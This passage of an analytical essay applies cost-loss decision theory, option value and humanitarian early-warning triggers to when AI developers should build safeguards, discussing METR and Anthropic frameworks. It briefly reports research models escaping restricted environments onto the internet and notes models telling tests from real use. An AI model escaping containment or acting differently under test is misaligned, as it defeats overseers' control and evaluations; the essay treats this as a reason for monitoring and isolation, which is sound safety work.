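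At 45% the developer should act, at a cost of 20, because 45% is above the later cost-loss ratio of 20/100. At 5% it should do nothing, for an average loss of 5. The average cost of waiting is therefore ¼ × 20 + ¾ × 5 = 8.75, which is less than the cost of 10 for acting now. The developer should wait, even though today's forecast of 15% is above today's cost-loss ratio of 10%.

The answer changes easily:

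| Change to the example | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.75 | Wait |
| The next forecast is perfect | 3 | Wait |
| The next forecast is 25% or 5%, equally likely | 12.5 | Act now |
| No better forecast is coming | 15 | Act now |
| A late start costs 30 | 11.25 | Act now |
| A late safeguard prevents only half the loss | 14.4 | Act now |

If no better forecast is coming, the probability will still be 15% when the price has risen to 20. Acting will no longer be worthwhile, so the developer that waits will be unprotected and lose 15 on average.

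If a late safeguard prevents only half the loss, a developer that acts at 45% loses 20 to the safeguard itself and still expects to lose another 22.5. The total of 42.5 is only slightly better than the 45 it would expect to lose by doing nothing. The weighted average of this total and the 5 from the other branch gives an expected loss from waiting of about 14.4.

Small changes to the original case can reverse the result. Waiting is no longer the better choice if a late start costs more than 25, or if a late safeguard prevents less than about 89% of the loss. When a safeguard takes a long time to build, starting late may well both raise the cost and make the safeguard less effective, so a developer that wants to wait should be able to explain why its late safeguard would work nearly as well as an early one.

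### Forecasting the next forecast

The formula uses p′ and q, which depend on how far the next forecast is likely to move, rather than today's probability of 15%. If the next forecast will be either 45% or 5%, the developer should wait, but if it will be either 25% or 5%, the developer should act now, even though today's probability and all the costs are the same in both cases. Someone making this decision therefore needs a forecast of the next forecast, or what Jewson and colleagues call "probabilities of probabilities".

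They show how to get one from a forecaster's past errors. Let e2 be the error of today's forecast and e1 the error of the next one. The revision is the difference between the two forecasts, and since both are forecasts of the same outcome, it equals e1 − e2. In a well-calibrated system the revision can't be correlated with the error that remains. If upward revisions usually went too far, for example, the forecaster would notice and make them smaller. Today's error then consists of two unrelated parts, the part that the revision will correct and the part that will remain, and the variances of unrelated quantities add:

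variance of the revision = variance of e2 − variance of e1

The variance of the revision equals the fall in error variance. In an earlier example, new evidence cut the standard deviation of a forecast date from 4 years to 2.4. The variance falls from 16 to 5.76, so the revision has a variance of 10.24 and a standard deviation of 3.2 years. A forecaster who expects to be much more certain next year must therefore expect the central date to move a lot.

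Jewson and colleagues use this variance to simulate many possible versions of the next forecast, centred on today's, and calculate the probability of the event under each. The share of versions with a probability above C1/L is p′, and the average probability among the rest is q.

They compared this method with three simpler ones: always waiting for the second forecast, always deciding on the first, and applying the ordinary cost-loss rule to each forecast as it arrives. On 10,000 computer-generated cases, none of the simpler methods ever beat theirs. The second-best method varied with the costs, so a user couldn't safely pick one of the simpler methods in advance.

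They also used real summer temperature forecasts for Stockholm, made 108 and 36 hours ahead. They calibrated the forecasts on ten summers and tested the methods on the next thirty, a total of 2,760 days. The typical error fell only from 4.21 to 3.79 degrees between the two forecasts, yet by the formula the forecast typically moved by about 1.8 degrees. Their method again did best overall. When late action cost half the loss or more, applying the ordinary rule twice sometimes did better, which they attribute mostly to noise in the smaller sample. Careful calculation helps less in those cases anyway, because late action costs so much that waiting rarely makes sense.

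Applying the ordinary rule to each forecast leads to the wrong decision in the worked example, though most people would probably do this by default. A developer using the rule would act at 15% because that is above 10%, without considering what it might learn by waiting.

AI forecasters don't have thirty summers of errors to draw on. In a later talk, Jewson and colleagues argued that weather services should consider publishing how their forecasts are likely to change. AI forecasters could do this too, by saying how wide they expect their range of dates to be in six months. A developer can also make a rough forecast of this kind for itself. Before a round of tests, it can list the possible results, estimate the chance of each, and write down what it would do in each case. If it would do the same thing after every result, it gains nothing by waiting.

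### More than two forecasts

The same reasoning applies to any number of forecasts if the decision-maker starts from the last one and works backwards, a method called dynamic programming. At each earlier date, the decision-maker compares the loss from acting now with the average loss from waiting and making the best choice at the next date.

We can extend the worked example to an earlier date, when the probability is 10%, acting means a loss of 8, and the next forecast is equally likely to be 15% or 5%. If it is 15%, the developer will be in the situation above, where the best choice has an expected loss of 8.75. If it is 5%, we assume no more news will come, so the developer does nothing and expects to lose 5. The expected loss from waiting is the average of the two, about 6.9. This is less than 8, so the developer should wait. Under the ordinary rule, it would again have acted, since 10%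 is above 8%.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of kinds of news that could arrive. In *Decision Making with Dynamic Uncertain Events*, Kalech and Reches (2015) study how to choose among several options while news about each keeps arriving. They prove that finding the best time to stop and choose is computationally hard, and offer two shortcuts, one that overestimates the value of waiting and one that underestimates it. In simulated stock-market decisions, the shortcut that underestimates waiting was usually about as good as the exact method when the cost of waiting rose steadily or at a growing rate. The other did slightly better when the cost rose at a slowing rate. The risk of a late safeguard usually grows faster as the expected crossing gets nearer, which is some reason to prefer a rule of thumb that errs towards starting early.

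A developer can follow a simple rule and wait another month only while the savings from waiting exceed the added probability of acting too late multiplied by the loss from acting too late.

Suppose having the safeguard a month later saves $7 million in running costs, and there is a 5% chance that the month's evidence will show the developer needn't build it, which would save $60 million. A month of waiting is then worth $7 million + (5% × $60 million) = $10 million. Being late would cost $500 million, and the forecast of the crossing is a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. Slack is the time between the date the safeguard would be ready if work started now and the expected date of the crossing.

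| Slack now | Added chance of being late after one more month | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 percentage points | $5 million |
| 9 months | 2.4 percentage points | $12 million |
| 6 months | 4.4 percentage points | $22 million |
| 1 month | 6.6 percentage points | $33 million |

The developer should wait if it has 12 months of slack, but start by the time it has nine. If being late would do five times as much harm, it should start at 14 months. If lateness does more harm the longer it lasts, the developer should also count an extra month of harm in the cases where it would have been late anyway.

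The marginal rule works when news arrives steadily, but it can fail when most of the news will come at once. Suppose each month of waiting adds 1 to the expected loss and saves only 0.5, but tests on a new model in three months will save 4 on average. A developer looking only one month ahead would start now. But waiting for the tests is better, because it gains 4 after a net loss of 1.5 over the three months. A developer that expects a large, informative test should therefore compare starting now with both waiting a month and waiting until the test.

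### When protection takes time to work

So far we have assumed that a developer's safeguards protect it as soon as it acts, even if it acts late. Real safeguards are more like hurricane evacuations, where people leave gradually and the number still in danger depends on when the evacuation began. In *Roads or Radar*, Kim and Bickel model a public official who gets up to 30 forecasts of an approaching storm, one every six hours. Each time, the official can order an evacuation, ignore the storm or wait for the next forecast.

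With p as the current probability that the storm will hit, the average costs are:

- for ignoring the storm, p times the full loss;
- for evacuating now, the cost of the evacuation plus p times the loss among those who won't get out in time;
- for waiting, a small cost of gathering information plus the average cost of the best choice at the next stage.

In the main example, the full loss is 5 and an evacuation costs 1. Evacuating at the start prevents the whole loss, but the part that can be prevented shrinks steadily to zero by stage 30. The probability of a hit starts at about 17%, so ignoring the storm would cost 0.83 on average, while evacuating immediately would cost 1. An official who waits and responds to the forecasts as well as possible has an expected cost of 0.485.

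One forecast of a hit raises the probability to 55%, which is enough for that official to order the evacuation. After stage 12, waiting is never the best choice.

If the official stops gathering information, evacuating makes sense only when p is above the cost of the evacuation divided by the loss it can still prevent. This threshold rises from 21% at stage 1 to 86% at stage 23, because the evacuation still costs 1 but prevents less loss as the storm approaches. From stage 24 on, evacuating costs at least as much as it can save, even if a hit is certain.

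Late action is more worthwhile for AI safeguards than for hurricane preparations, because a hurricane passes but a dangerous capability remains. A safeguard that arrives six months late still protects people afterwards. But waiting is also riskier with AI, because a developer doesn't know which stage it has reached, while the official in the model knows that the storm will arrive at stage 30 if it arrives at all.

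Kim and Bickel asked whether to spend money on faster evacuations or better forecasts. When evacuation is faster in their model, the official can wait until stage 18. Doubling the speed again extends this to stage 22, which gives the official four more forecasts, or one more day. The first improvements in speed help the most. Instant evacuation would be worth as much as a perfect forecast, since the official could wait until the last minute, with the storm in view.

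Forecasts can improve a great deal too. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) reports that 72-hour predictions of hurricane tracks are now more accurate than 24-hour predictions were forty years ago. But Kim and Bickel describe a 1990 finding by Katz and Murphy that forecasts below a certain quality have no economic value in decisions made over several stages, and that above that threshold their value rises at an increasing rate. A modest improvement in a poor year-ahead AI forecast might therefore be worth nothing, while cutting a month from build time lets the developer wait for a forecast a month more recent. For most developers, building faster is probably the better investment, especially since they have more control over build time.

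Halting training is the closest AI equivalent to an instant evacuation. A developer that is certain to halt in time can wait for very good evidence about other safeguards. However, Kim and Bickel assume that evacuating costs 1 no matter how late it happens, while a last-minute halt may cost far more than a safeguard started a year earlier. In the worked example, waiting would be the wrong choice if a halt cost more than 25.

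### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

In economics, option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). For example, a government that preserves a valley today can still dam it later, but it can't restore the valley after building the dam. Comparing only the average benefits of damming and preserving leaves out what the government might learn in the meantime.

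Dixit and Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in a 1994 book. A firm that can build a factory has something like a stock option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up the firm's option, so the investment has to earn enough to cover the value of that option as well as the price of the factory.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that option value in investment theory is formally the same as option value in environmental economics. Option value is the average result of choosing after new information arrives, minus the average result of choosing beforehand the option that looks best on average. It can't be negative, because someone who gets the information can ignore it.

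In the worked example, the average loss is 10 from acting now, 15 from waiting without the next forecast, and 8.75 from waiting with it. For a developer that has already decided to wait, the forecast is therefore worth 15 − 8.75 = 6.25. But the average loss from waiting without a forecast is 5 higher than from acting now, so the net gain from waiting for the forecast is 6.25 − 5 = 1.25.

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility, and an opportunity to learn. Whether it favours waiting depends on what is irreversible. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which work in opposite directions. A power station can't get back the money it spends on pollution filters, which is a reason to wait before requiring them. But damage to an ecosystem can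 also be permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete.

Both kinds of irreversibility affect AI safeguards. Suppose the developer in the worked example acts now and pays 10, but can recover 8 by dropping the safeguard if the next forecast is 5%. In that case it spends a net 2 and accepts an average loss of 5, for a total of 7. Its average cost falls to ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 7 = 7.75, which makes acting now cheaper than waiting. Acting now becomes the cheaper choice once the developer can recover about two thirds of what it spent. A company that monitors its models can return the computing power to research if the danger turns out to be remote, but it can't recover much of the cost of a secure data centre. If the two are otherwise equally useful, it should therefore be quicker to start monitoring than to start building the data centre.

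Some harm is irreversible. If a thief copies a model's weights, for example, the developer can't recall them, and security added a month later can't protect that model. This is the case in which a late safeguard prevents only part of the loss, and acting now was the better choice in it, by 10 to 14.4.

Economists disagree about which effect is usually stronger. Pindyck modelled a policy whose whole cost is irrecoverable, with damage that fluctuates unpredictably. In this model, society should wait until the damage is γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour the policy, where γ is greater than 1 and falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend in the damage and a yearly volatility of 20%, γ is 2 and the damage must reach twice that level. If volatility is 40%, the multiple is about 3.7. Pindyck also describes work by Kolstad, who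 found that when part of the policy's cost is irrecoverable, uncertainty could either raise or lower the amount society should pollute today. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the irreversibility of policy costs often has the larger effect, and has revisited the question for damage that begins at a tipping point.

Applying Pindyck's multiple to dangerous AI would be a mistake. In his model, pollution does a little more damage each year, so a society that waits a year too long suffers about one extra year of damage. A year without protection against a biological attack might bring no harm or the entire loss. Pindyck's result is a better guide to harms that build up gradually and visibly, such as rising fraud, where a developer can watch the trend and respond.

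### Adopting a risky technology while learning about it

Waiting to add safeguards leaves a model unprotected for longer. When economists write about waiting for better information on AI, they often mean that society should hold back the technology. These delays have opposite effects on risk, so an argument for one shouldn't be used as an argument for the other.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster comes, some sectors that use the technology won't be able to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that the technology is dangerous. A sector should adopt when the extra output it would gain now is greater than its expected loss, which is the chance that a disaster comes now, times the chance that the sector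 couldn't stop using the technology, times what it would then lose. This has the same form as the marginal rule above.

They find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time. In their numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

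The counterintuitive result that a better technology should spread more slowly depends on two assumptions. The first is that the damage grows with the technology's power. The second is that benefits grow at 3.8% a year and are discounted at 4%, so a short delay reduces their present value very little. If damages are small compared with output, faster growth favours faster adoption, and the calculation breaks down if growth reaches the discount rate.

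Their society learns slowly. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen from 20% to about 8%. Even this pace may be too optimistic for AI, because they assume that whether the technology is dangerous never changes. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a good record for one model is limited evidence about a more capable one.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where society discovers harms only through real use. Gans's model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes a harm more likely to show up in time for the second.

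Suppose each period of full use brings a benefit of 1, and a damage of 4 if the technology is harmful. Without any learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose that people can learn by using the technology and can give it up afterwards, and that benefits in the second period count for 90% of those in the first. At a 30% chance of harm, full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. There is a 70% chance that the technology proves safe, and the second period is then worth 0.9, or 0.63 on average. The trial is worth making. It remains so up to a chance of harm of about 39%. (The general formula is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) for a benefit b, a damage d and a discount factor δ; Gans's draft has a wrong sign in the denominator.)

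If society can't give the technology up, the same numbers lead to more caution. At a 20% chance of harm, it should adopt about 69% of the way in the first period instead of fully. At 26%, it should adopt about 47% of the way, although without learning it wouldn't adopt at all. At 30%, it should stay out. Gans's general results compare adoption in the first period with what it would be if nobody could learn anything:

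| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower if society is optimistic; can be faster if it is pessimistic |
| In the lab, or as time passes | No change | Slower if society is optimistic; no change if it is pessimistic |

An optimistic society here is one that would have adopted without learning anything.

The two papers therefore disagree mostly about where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave experiments in a few sectors to future work. Gans seems to be right that laboratory tests will miss a lot when the harm depends on how millions of people respond, as when students learn less or a new feed algorithm changes how people behave. Gans's examples are mainly of this kind, along with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the paper treats catastrophic risk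 as mostly a separate matter. Learning by doing makes little sense for a biological weapon, because the observation that would settle the question is the attack that the safeguard is meant to prevent.

### When only building the model gives the answer

A developer may have to build a model to find out how dangerous it is, even if it never releases it, and this weakens the case for waiting. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A developer that postpones both the safeguard and the model may learn very little about that model. If it postpones only the safeguard, it learns a great deal, but it takes on some of the risk before it knows how dangerous the model is.

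In the worked example, waiting was better by only 1.25. But getting the next forecast may require building and testing an unprotected model, which could cause the loss of 100 before the results are in. Each percentage point of that risk adds about 1 to the expected loss from waiting. If the risk is above about 1.25%, the developer should put the safeguard in place before building the model.

The size of x depends on the danger and on the safeguard. A model that could help amateurs make weapons does little harm of that kind while it stays inside the company, so the developer can study it at fairly low risk if nobody can steal the weights. The developer can then wait for the tests before building filters on users' requests, as long as that leaves enough time to build them, but it has to secure the weights first. For a model that might take harmful actions on its own, the tests themselves can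 be dangerous. OpenAI's research models got out of their restricted environments or onto the internet twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, before any customer had used them. Developers therefore need working monitoring and isolation before they run the experiment that would show whether the model needs them.

A developer can also learn without building the full model, by testing smaller models, partly trained versions, or its previous model with better tools. These tests reduce x, but they are less informative about the finished model, so p′ and q are closer to what they would be with no new forecast. A developer can justify waiting for the results if they would change its decision. Gans notes that lab learning works best when the process studied in the lab stays the same in real use. That condition is harder to meet with models that can distinguish tests from real use.

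A developer that is behind its competitors can more reasonably wait. If a leading company has already built an equally capable model and published what it found, the follower gets much of the information without taking the risk. The leader has nobody to learn from in this way, so it has the weakest case for delaying its own safeguards. Other developers can use the results of the leader's tests, which gives them a reason to share the cost of testing.

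## Preparing in stages and setting the trigger early

In the worked example, the developer could either build the whole safeguard now or start nothing until the next forecast. If a late safeguard prevents only half the loss, building now costs 10 and waiting costs 14.4. But a developer can also do part of the work now and leave the expensive part until it knows more.

Suppose the developer spends 2 now on preparation, such as designing a security upgrade, vetting suppliers and testing a prototype. It can then wait for the next forecast before ordering the rest for 15, and the safeguard will still work in full. As before, the next forecast has a one in four chance of being 45% and a three in four chance of being 5%. At 45% the developer places the order. At 5% it does nothing more and expects to lose 5. The average cost is 2 + (¼ × 15) + (¾ × 5) = 2 + 3.75 + 3.75 = 9.5, which is lower than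 for either of the other choices.

If the danger turns out to be serious, the developer has paid 17 for something it could have bought for 10. Preparing is still cheaper on average because three times out of four the developer never buys the rest. The advantage is narrow, though:

| Change to the example | Average cost of preparing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Prepare |
| Preparation costs 3 | 10.5 | Act now |
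| The later order costs 18 | 10.25 | Act now |
| The prepared safeguard prevents only 90% of the loss | 10.6 | Act now |
| The next forecast is 25% or 5%, equally likely | 12 | Act now |
| An unprepared late start, at 20, would work in full | 9.5 | Wait (8.75) |

The last row shows that preparation is worth its cost only if it solves a problem caused by starting late. It suits safeguards that combine slow, cheap steps with quick, expensive ones. Monitoring is a good candidate because designing and testing the monitors takes months, but most of the expense is the computing power to run them. Preparation helps less with a secure data centre, because construction is both slow and expensive.

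### How humanitarian agencies do it

Disaster agencies have used staged triggers for about a decade, under the name "anticipatory action". The United Nations' emergency response fund (CERF) and its partners agree in advance on each plan's trigger, activities and funding. By mid-November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 such plans in 20 countries, covering an estimated 5.6 million people (CERF, 2025).

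Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes the plan for floods on the Jamuna river. It had two triggers:

- **Readiness, ten days ahead:** a global forecasting model gives more than a 50% chance that the river's flow will exceed a level it reaches about once in five years.
- **Activation, five days ahead:** the national forecasting model predicts water at least 0.85 metres above the government's "danger level".

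The agencies chose 0.85 metres by starting from the harm. At about one metre above the danger level, water reaches the floors of houses and people have to leave. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the agencies lowered the trigger by 15 centimetres. This small margin covers only the low end of the usual error, but the agencies could explain how they chose it.

On 4 July 2020, the long-range forecast showed severe floods from 18 July, which set off the readiness trigger. Under the plan, that was enough for CERF to release the money, and it did so within four hours. More than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water became life-threatening. When the plan was activated again in July 2024, CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alerts, according to South Asia Times' *Early Warning*. Nobody had to debate whether to act because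 they had settled that beforehand. AI developers could save time in the same way by approving budgets and pauses before the test results come in.

The readiness trigger has a mediocre record. Hassan checked what both triggers would have done since 1987. The readiness trigger would have produced five alerts, two of them leading to activation. The activation trigger would have been met five times, three of them without an earlier readiness alert. The plan allowed for this by having CERF release the money on activation even if no readiness alert had come first. A developer with an unreliable early warning should likewise act on a later alert, and never doubt it because the early one was absent.

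### Choosing the trigger values

Mozambique's drought system takes the opposite approach and requires two alerts in a row. Forecasters issue a new seasonal forecast each month. If the probability of severe drought passes a set value, agencies get ready, and if the next month's probability also passes the value set for that forecast, they act (Guimarães Nobre, Towner and colleagues, 2024, *Ready, Set & Go! An anticipatory action system against droughts*).

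Guimarães Nobre and colleagues chose the two values separately for each district and period. They tried all 10,201 pairs of whole percentages from 0 to 100 and scored each pair by the droughts it would have missed and the false alarms it would have raised. Requiring two alerts raised the share of districts with an acceptable trigger from 59% to 73%. It also caught more droughts with fewer false alarms, probably because each value can be lower when a second forecast has to agree.

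They also made two sets of triggers. Districts already in trouble, for instance after a drought the year before, get "emergency" triggers, which give more false alarms but miss fewer droughts. This follows the cost-loss rule, under which the same forecast justifies action sooner where the loss would be greater.

The chosen triggers caught 61–77% of past droughts on average, and 10–16% of their alarms were false. The second range is the false-alarm *ratio*, the share of warnings that prove wrong, whereas the false-alarm rate used so far is the share of non-events with a warning. The two can differ a lot. The forecaster in the earlier example had a false-alarm rate of 20% but a ratio of 50%, because 16 of the 32 warnings were false.

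Both figures probably make the triggers look better than they are. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues scored the triggers on the same years they had used to choose them, 1993 to 2021. A drought this severe comes about once in six or seven years, so each district had only four or five in the record. With so few droughts, the best of ten thousand pairs will look good partly by luck. They also did not count an alarm as false if the rains were poor but just short of a severe drought. An AI developer that tuned its triggers to past models would have the same problem with even fewer cases.

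In about two thirds of northern districts, the most accurate forecast of a drought from November to January was the one issued in November. The agencies need at least a month to act, so they had to choose from earlier, less accurate forecasts.

Few organisations go to this much trouble. *Applying probabilistic flood forecasting in FIM*, a technical report on flood management in the UK, describes a basic method in which managers use judgement and local knowledge to pick a trigger probability, such as 20%, 40% or 60%. More careful methods derive the trigger from costs and benefits, or compare the average damage from the forecast water levels with the cost of acting.

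### What preparation gains, and how long the proof takes

Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods*, measured how much a preparatory step helps. In their model of a flood-prone area in Uganda, the main action is to build a ring of sandbags. Agencies can train volunteers 14 days ahead, which makes the sandbags cheaper and quicker to place.

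For small floods, training saved money but did not change the best time to start building. For medium floods, it moved the best time from seven days ahead to six, so the agencies could wait for one more daily forecast. For big floods, training helped somewhat, but the system was still worth little because without training the budget would protect at most 30% of the area. Preparation can't make up for a safeguard that is too small for the danger. The study is a demonstration rather than a test on real disasters, because its "floods" were fairly ordinary high flows and only 12 of them were big.

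Even a good trigger system can take years to show a benefit. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) simulated agencies that follow a forecast and agencies that never act. The event they face happens one year in five and causes a $1,000 loss, which an agency can prevent for $200. If a forecast catches over 80% of events and under half of its alarms are false, then after two uses an agency that follows it has at least a 75% chance of being better off than one that never acts. Raising that chance to 95% takes at least ten uses. With a forecast that catches 40% of events and has 60% false alarms, reaching 95% takes at least 50 years.

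Developers will probably get fewer than ten tries at forecasting a dangerous AI capability. They and their critics will therefore have to judge a trigger by its design, because developers can't wait for a track record to justify the trigger and critics can't conclude much from one or two false alarms.

### Early-warning tests for AI

AI developers have several ways to trigger work on safety measures before a model reaches a capability threshold. For each, it matters how much time there is between the trigger and the threshold, and whether anyone chose that margin to match the time needed to build the measures.

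METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the leading ones, has the clearest staged design. The company runs inexpensive benchmark tests and sets a threshold score for each, well below what human experts and the leading models of early 2024 achieved. Once a model passes any of these thresholds, the company must run more intensive tests and get a third party's approval before it scales up its leading models further.

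Under the template, staff also give the chief executive regular forecasts of when models will pass the early scores, and the company publishes a timeline for reaching each level of security as capabilities advance. This comes close to tying the trigger to the time needed to build the safety measures. But METR left the scores blank, so each company sets its own margin. To set it sensibly, a company would have to estimate how long models take to get from a given score to the dangerous ability, and choose a score that leaves at least enough time to build the measures.

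The template also requires the company to halt development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the intensive tests, that its security matches the model's capabilities. That is much shorter than the seven months or more that Anthropic spent on its ASL-3 safeguards, so a company can meet the deadline only if it has done most of the work in advance.

### Limits on growth between tests

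Another kind of margin limits how far a model can advance before someone tests it again. METR's template requires new tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Anthropic adopted similar limits when it revised its policy in 2024, after finding that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. The revision also dropped the sixfold buffer that was in its first policy.

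How long these margins last depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, an m-fold margin lasts log m / log g years. Anthropic's current policy uses ninefold growth as its example of a normal year, with threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, because two normal years of growth would fit into one.

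| Growth in effective compute per year | A 4× margin lasts | A 6× margin lasts | Margin needed for a 12-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15 months | 20 months | 3× |
| 9× | 7.6 months | 9.8 months | 9× |
| 81× | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 81× |

The old sixfold buffer would have been roughly long enough for a seven-month build at the middle rate of progress, but not at the fastest. A fixed margin gives less time when progress speeds up, so a company that always wants twelve months to prepare has to widen its margin as its models improve faster.

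The interval between tests uses up some of the margin as well. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to build, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and tests are six months apart. A model could pass the early-warning level the day after a test, and the company wouldn't find out until effective compute had grown threefold. It would grow another ninefold while the company built the safeguard, so the early-warning level has to be 27 times (3 × 9) lower than the danger level. This assumes that a dangerous ability arrives at a predictable amount of effective compute, which may not be true of a given ability.

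Anthropic's 2024 policy also contained something like a readiness trigger. It turned the threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but not the full safeguards. The current policy has no such stage for automated AI research, although Anthropic writes there that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible. But a forecast can count towards the threshold itself, which a model can meet if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because of automated research.

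The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk. METR notes that at least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. This ensures that a company has thought about the next danger, but the next tier could be a month or five years away. The code also asks companies to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached. A company can turn that date into a usable trigger by subtracting both the time needed to build the next tier's safeguards and a margin for error.

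### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Under METR's template, a company must put safeguards in place or halt unless it has reasonably strong evidence that a model is not dangerous. Anthropic followed this rule with its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI followed it with Astra in 2026.

The rule gives some advance warning, because testers usually stop being able to rule out an ability before a model has it. Less precise tests give a longer warning. Suppose a test's error has a standard deviation equal to three months of progress, and the company acts once it can no longer be 95% sure that the model is below the threshold. On average, it will then act 1.64 × 3 = 4.9 months before the model crosses the threshold. If better tests halve the error, the warning shrinks to about two and a half months, but the safeguard still takes just as long to build.

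A company that improves its tests should move its trigger further below the threshold, or it will have less time to prepare. It could ask whether it can rule out that a model *one build time from now* will be dangerous. That question needs a forecast, and the answer will be "no" much more often than for a current model.

The rule has the opposite problem when tests saturate. Testers then can't rule anything out, so the trigger is always on and doesn't help a company decide when to start on an expensive safeguard.

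### False alarms and lost trust

The cost-loss rule implies that many early alarms will be false. If each alarm comes with a calibrated 10% chance of danger, five in a row will all be false 59% of the time, so five straight false alarms are hardly evidence that the system is broken.

People may still lose patience with a system that makes mistakes. Bischiniotis and colleagues cite research by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which frequent false alarms made a warning system less credible and people less likely to respond to later alerts. MacLeod and colleagues worry that a few false alarms and misses soon after a programme starts could lead its funders to cancel it, even if it would have been worthwhile in the long run.

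There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. Bischiniotis and colleagues know of no extensive record of such intangible harms and left them out of their model. The Bangladesh plan is modest evidence that this matters less, because the agencies kept the system even though its designers knew that about three in five readiness alerts would lead to nothing. The *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, describes the system's extension to more of the country. This doesn't show how villagers would react to repeated false alarms, because the readiness alerts go to the agencies.

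Staging the alerts may make sense because false alarms do less harm before customers are affected. Engineers might waste a month on a design that the company doesn't use, but customers who lose access to a model for no visible reason may stop believing the company. A developer can tolerate many false alarms at the readiness stage if it tells its staff in advance how many to expect and keeps the response to each one small. It should still report them to an outside reviewer so that others can tell whether it is ignoring them.

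False alarms are also harder to identify with AI than with floods. Everyone can see whether the river rose, but nobody has established whether Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need its safeguards. People can therefore count the same precaution as a false alarm or a success, depending on whether they already thought the risk was real.

### Preparing for the wrong danger

The earlier a developer starts preparing, the less it knows about what it is protecting against. In 2023, for example, Anthropic set a threshold for self-copying models, partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. A year later, it concluded that the abilities it had described wouldn't require ASL-3 safeguards. If a model had reached the threshold in the meantime, the company would have had to build expensive protection that it soon considered unnecessary.

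Safeguards can also target the wrong route to harm. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it argued that the biological threat that concerned it involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. If so, spending money to stop a few sophisticated employees from stealing the weights did little to reduce this threat. The argument was convenient for Anthropic, which was about to activate the standard, but it could still be right.

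Staging reduces this risk if the early work is general. Volunteers who can fill sandbags are useful however high the wall has to be. For an AI developer, this kind of work includes hiring security staff, keeping logs that later monitors can read, and building a classifier system that engineers can retrain on a new topic. Details that depend on a particular threat, such as which questions to block, can wait for the later trigger.

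### Standing down

Humanitarian plans include an end point for the actions they trigger. The Uganda model treats a ring of sandbags as protection for 30 days, after which repeating the work requires a new forecast that justifies it. MacLeod and colleagues note that agencies can also take back supplies they have sent out if a later forecast shows that the danger has receded.

AI safeguards mostly lack such rules. Anthropic's current policy is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with no test for removing them. This makes some sense because a model's ability to help make a weapon, unlike a flood, doesn't recede. *A framework for comparing permanent and forecast-based flood risk-reduction strategies* finds that temporary measures are likely to be better value than permanent ones when floods are improbable. A danger that is already present and will persist calls for permanent protection.

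But a company that acts because it can't rule out a danger will sometimes act when there is none. Better tests might later show that the model falls well short of the threshold. The danger can also shrink, for instance if software makers fix the flaws a model could exploit. Without a way to lift its safety measures, the company remains burdened by ones it doesn't need.

Whether a company can lift a safeguard later affects how early it should act. In the last section, a developer that could recover 8 of the 10 it spent if the next forecast was 5% had an average cost of 7.75, compared with 9.5 for preparing. A company that can lift a safeguard after good news can therefore justify putting it in place sooner. If it expects every safeguard to be permanent, it has a reason to delay the trigger or dispute the test results.

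A stand-down rule should be slower to take effect than the trigger, so that a safeguard doesn't switch on and off with each noisy test. It should also depend on how long the company would take to restore the safeguard. A company can switch a filter back on in a day, so removing it is a fairly small risk if nobody can copy the model in the meantime. Before disbanding a security team that took a year to assemble, the company needs to be confident that it won't need the team in the coming year. In most cases the company should return to the readiness stage and keep the designs, staff and logs, which cost little to keep and took the longest to put in place.

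### Who has to prove what

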